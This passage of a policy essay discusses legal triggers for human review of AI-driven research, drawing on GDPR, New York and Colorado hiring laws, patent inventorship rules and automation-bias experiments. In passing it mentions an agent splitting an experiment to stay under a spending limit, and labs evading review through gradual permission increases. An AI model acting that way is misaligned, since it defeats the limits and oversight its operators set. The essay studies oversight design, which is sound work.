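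As with research on pathogens, the government can enforce these rules only against people it funds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier and customer. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

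### Writing a similar condition for AI research

A baseline that resets with each new model is a danger for AI rules. Suppose a law requires a review whenever a new model makes researchers at least 50% more productive than the previous model did. Three models that each add 40% would never trigger a review, although together they would raise productivity 2.7-fold (1.4³). If the baseline is instead the last *reviewed* model, the second model triggers a review because productivity has by then risen by 96%. Anthropic's test of the pace of progress already uses a historical rate as its baseline.

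AI developers are well placed to use fixed baselines because they can store a model and retest it years later on new tasks, with the same software around it. The regulator should keep access to a copy, or at least to the results, so that a developer can't lose the evidence.

A stop-and-report condition could also work better in AI than it did for EcoHealth. For example, the invented laboratory's agents might have to stop building on any experimental model that beats a stored reference model by more than ten points on a research test. The developer would then have 24 hours to tell the regulator, and work could resume only after a review. Software could apply the halt automatically, as it does in the new DNA printers, so compliance wouldn't depend on a researcher recognising the result. The law should also require logs that an outside auditor can obtain directly, even when a contractor or foreign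 partner runs the experiment.

Reviewing every change is less practical in AI research than in biology. A biologist's grant proposal lists the planned experiments, and the 2026 policy requires an update if the aims, key staff or institutions change. An AI laboratory may run thousands of experiments in a month. Its regulator would have to review larger changes, such as letting agents approve each other's work, giving them much more computing power or using a new model for research. It would also need to consider smaller changes together. Otherwise, a laboratory could avoid review by expanding its agents' permissions a little each week, just as an agent could split a big experiment to stay below a spending limit.

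The length of the review is also a problem. Ninety days is tolerable for a five-year grant, but a developer that kept working at the fivefold pace in OpenAI's threshold would be three model generations ahead by the end of the review.

Some of the biology rules have no useful equivalent in AI research. Frontier developers don't depend on research grants, so a government could not enforce conditions by threatening to withdraw funding. Biologists can design a virus on a computer without violating the 2026 policy, because the prohibition applies only when somebody plans to make it. AI research has no such physical step, because a model that improves its successor's training code has already done the work the law is meant to cover.

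On the other hand, an AI regulator would have far fewer laboratories to watch. NIH awarded more than $32 billion in research grants in the 2021 fiscal year, and it overlooked one missing report among the many it was due. A regulator responsible for half a dozen frontier developers could notice a missing report by the next day.

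## Does a required human stay in charge? Evidence from laws on automated decisions

An AI regulator could easily confirm that a developer has people approving its agents' work, but it would be much harder to find out whether those people exercise any judgement. Laws on credit, hiring and patents already depend on how much of a decision or an invention comes from a machine, and researchers have run many experiments on how well people correct machine advice.

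### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

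The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because a bank could have an employee confirm each refusal. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token involvement doesn't count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But an outsider can rarely tell whether an employee with that authority ever uses it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found a way around this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

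The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On that basis, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the woman no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

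The judgment applies the law to the step that settles the outcome in practice, even if a person acts later. In AI research, an agent's recommendation would therefore count as the decision if researchers nearly always adopt it. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks use the score. A court would need similar evidence about each laboratory. The CJEU also didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it, so the sorites problem arises here too.

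A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because people should usually follow good advice. If a fraction *q* of an AI system's proposals are flawed and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the flaws, without rejecting any sound proposals, the reviewer accepts

1 − *qc*

of all proposals.

| Proposals that are flawed | Accepted by a reviewer who catches 90% of flaws | Accepted by a reviewer who catches 10% |
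|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The acceptance rate easily distinguishes a careful reviewer from a careless one when a fifth of the proposals are flawed, but hardly does when only 1% are. A test like the one in SCHUFA therefore becomes less informative as AI gets better, though a regulator could still use it to decide which laboratories to look at more closely.

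The CJEU's reading made it easier for people to demand explanations. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* describes a later case from February 2025, in which a phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The European Commission has since tried to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

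### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer may not use such a tool unless it has had "a bias audit within one year of the use of the tool", has published information about the audit and has notified candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer

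- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

Under the second test, the law applies if an employer gives the tool a weight of 34% and two other criteria 33% each, but not if the tool and an interview count for 50% each, because neither outweighs the other. An employer can therefore escape the law by merging two criteria on paper, without reducing the tool's influence.

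In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for the required disclosures from 391 employers and found that only 18, under 5%, had posted an audit. The study can't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many used a covered tool. Compliance would be 90% if 20 of them did, but 9% if 200 did. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its managers keep enough discretion to put it outside the law. The study does show that job applicants can seldom learn anything from the disclosures, although informing them was one of the law's main purposes.

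Later evidence is more damaging. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised how the city handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The violations were unconfirmed, but the size of the gap suggests that the city was missing many. According to the Comptroller's announcement, *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, so the employers who ignored the law most completely were the hardest for the city to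 find.

A law on AI research could avoid this by requiring every frontier developer to file a report, including those that believe their human involvement exempts them. A missing report would then be a clear violation, and inspectors could check a sample of the claimed exemptions. The 2026 biology policy allows such checks on researchers who declare their work harmless.

### Colorado's change of wording

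Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have covered systems that make consequential decisions about people, or are a "substantial factor" in those decisions, but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, about six weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

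The test is now whether a system "materially influences" a decision. According to the law firm ZwillGen, this means the system's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or recommending candidates.

Lawyers disagree about whether the new test covers more or less than the old one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new test may be easier to meet, since a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. ZwillGen considers it somewhat narrower. Both could be right about different cases. A score that contributes 5% of a candidate's total and decides a close contest may now count when it might not have before. A prominent ranking that a manager reads and ignores probably doesn't count, because it didn't affect the decision.

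The second part of the test is hard to prove because it depends on what the manager would have decided without the ranking. Colorado's statute also sets no numerical threshold for "de minimis", which export law usually sets at 25%. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that state officials must now write detailed rules, which were optional under the old law. Those rules may resolve some of the uncertainty.

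### Who invented it?

Patent law comes closest to the problem of automated research, because applying it requires deciding whether a person or a machine had the idea. In the United States only a human can be an inventor, so an invention that no human conceived can't be patented.

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to judge AI-assisted inventions by the *Pannu* factors, which courts had developed to decide whether several people invented something together. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New inventorship guidance on AI-assisted inventions* (2025), the factors require each inventor to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, to make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention, and to do more than explain what is already well known. Under the 2024 guidance, someone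 who merely recognised the value of an AI system's output was not necessarily an inventor.

The USPTO withdrew all of this in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) says that an AI system is not a person and so can't be a joint inventor. If one human works with AI, there is no other inventor whose contribution needs to be compared. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even when it generates ideas. The *Pannu* factors now matter only for dividing credit among several humans.

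The ordinary test of "conception" remains. The inventor must have had in mind "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

Suppose a researcher at the hypothetical laboratory tells agents to halve the memory that training needs. She has a goal but no solution, so she has not conceived anything yet. The agents present a working method the next day, and within hours she can explain every step. The guidance doesn't directly address whether she conceived the method or only learned it. She would pass a comprehension audit, because it tests whether she understands the work, not where the idea came from.

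Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed, since both versions of the guidance rely on the same court decisions. They think the new leadership wants examiners to be more flexible and grant more patents. A trigger based on "significant human contribution" could shift in the same way if the statute leaves the phrase undefined, because each administration can tell its officials to apply it more strictly or more loosely.

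Patent examiners normally presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The strongest check comes later, when a competitor accused of copying has a reason to attack the patent and can demand documents in court. A developer that exaggerated its researchers' role to satisfy a law on AI research would face no such opponent, so inspectors would have to investigate its claims themselves. Patent law also doesn't stop anyone from letting AI invent things. It only withholds the patent, which a laboratory that keeps its methods secret may not want.

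### How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

All these laws assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when the machine is wrong. But people sometimes rely too much on automated output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested it in a setting close to AI research. They asked 36 programmers to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent.

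The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's signed approval would therefore be weak evidence that the code works. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

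Activity was a poor sign of careful review. The programmers who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but they spent more of that time not typing. If a law measured engagement by clicks, comments or messages to the agent, less careful reviewers could score highest.

Radiologists make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so the experiment doesn't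 measure how often radiologists make such mistakes in hospitals.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on questions the AI had answered correctly, but didn't meaningfully help on those it had answered incorrectly. The AI had low confidence on these questions, where a human check matters most.

Other studies are more encouraging. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. A hospital trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' information for specialists,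 *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors simply copied the AI's assessments into their notes. But the comparison did not test whether they would have noticed a serious error.

Researchers at frontier developers are experts doing their own jobs, so they may do better than online workers. But they review far more output, and their agents' remaining errors are likely to be subtle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

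### Adding effort, money or a second reviewer

A law that tries to prevent rubber-stamping by making reviewers show their work can backfire. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. That half overlooked more errors than the other half but also rejected fewer correct figures, so the two halves were about equally accurate overall.

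Approval systems often let a person accept a change with one click but ask for reasons when they reject it. If the main danger is a missed fault, the law should require at least as much effort to approve as to reject. For example, a reviewer who approves a change might have to state which failure they looked for and how they ruled it out.

Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this had no consistent effect. A larger bonus might have worked, or people may have already been trying and not known enough. They caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. A person's attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors. A developer that chose its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers would probably get worse reviews.

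Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. In the programming experiment, the share of people who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Suppose half of a laboratory's defects are as hard as the first and half as easy as the second. One reviewer misses 58.5% of them on average. If every defect were equally hard and the reviewers worked independently, two would both miss 0.585², or 34%. With the mixture, they both miss

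(0.92² + 0.25²) / 2,

or about 45%, because the defects that fool one person tend to fool the next.

### What makes review better

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, though their confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every participant received the feedback and there was no comparison group.

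Seeing the agent fail had a much shorter effect. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that one obvious failure won't keep a team alert for long.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations can worsen over-reliance, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on an AI's verdict when they saw it alongside the AI's reasoning, but showing them two opposing arguments seemed to reduce this. Reviewers at a laboratory could write down the result they expect before reading the agents' analysis, or have a second agent argue against that analysis.

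Better displays alone may not make human oversight effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Accountability has a better record. The 1996 experiment on checking automated systems supports it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias. But holding people responsible is unfair, and probably useless, if they can't change anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers need clear authority to overrule the system, training that includes cases where it is known to be wrong, and protection from career damage when they slow work down. Without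 that protection, a researcher whose promotion depends on how many experiments the team completes has a good reason not to stop one.

Many human-in-the-loop duties therefore seem hollow, at least those that require only a person's presence or signature. But the experiments give no reason to abandon human review, since even the unaided programmers fixed over a third of the defects that had passed every automatic check. They suggest that a law should require evidence that reviewers catch errors, rather than proof that they were present.

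The planted errors that a regulator could use to set an audit trigger would also serve this purpose. Under a statute, human approval might count only if a laboratory's reviewers caught at least 80% of them. With 30 planted errors, a team that caught 24 could have a true catch rate from about 63% to 90%, so the regulator would need more errors or several quarters of results. The errors would also have to be as subtle as the agents' real ones, because a laboratory could easily reach 80% if most were spelling mistakes. Promptly telling reviewers which errors they had missed would give them the kind of feedback that the programmers received between rounds.
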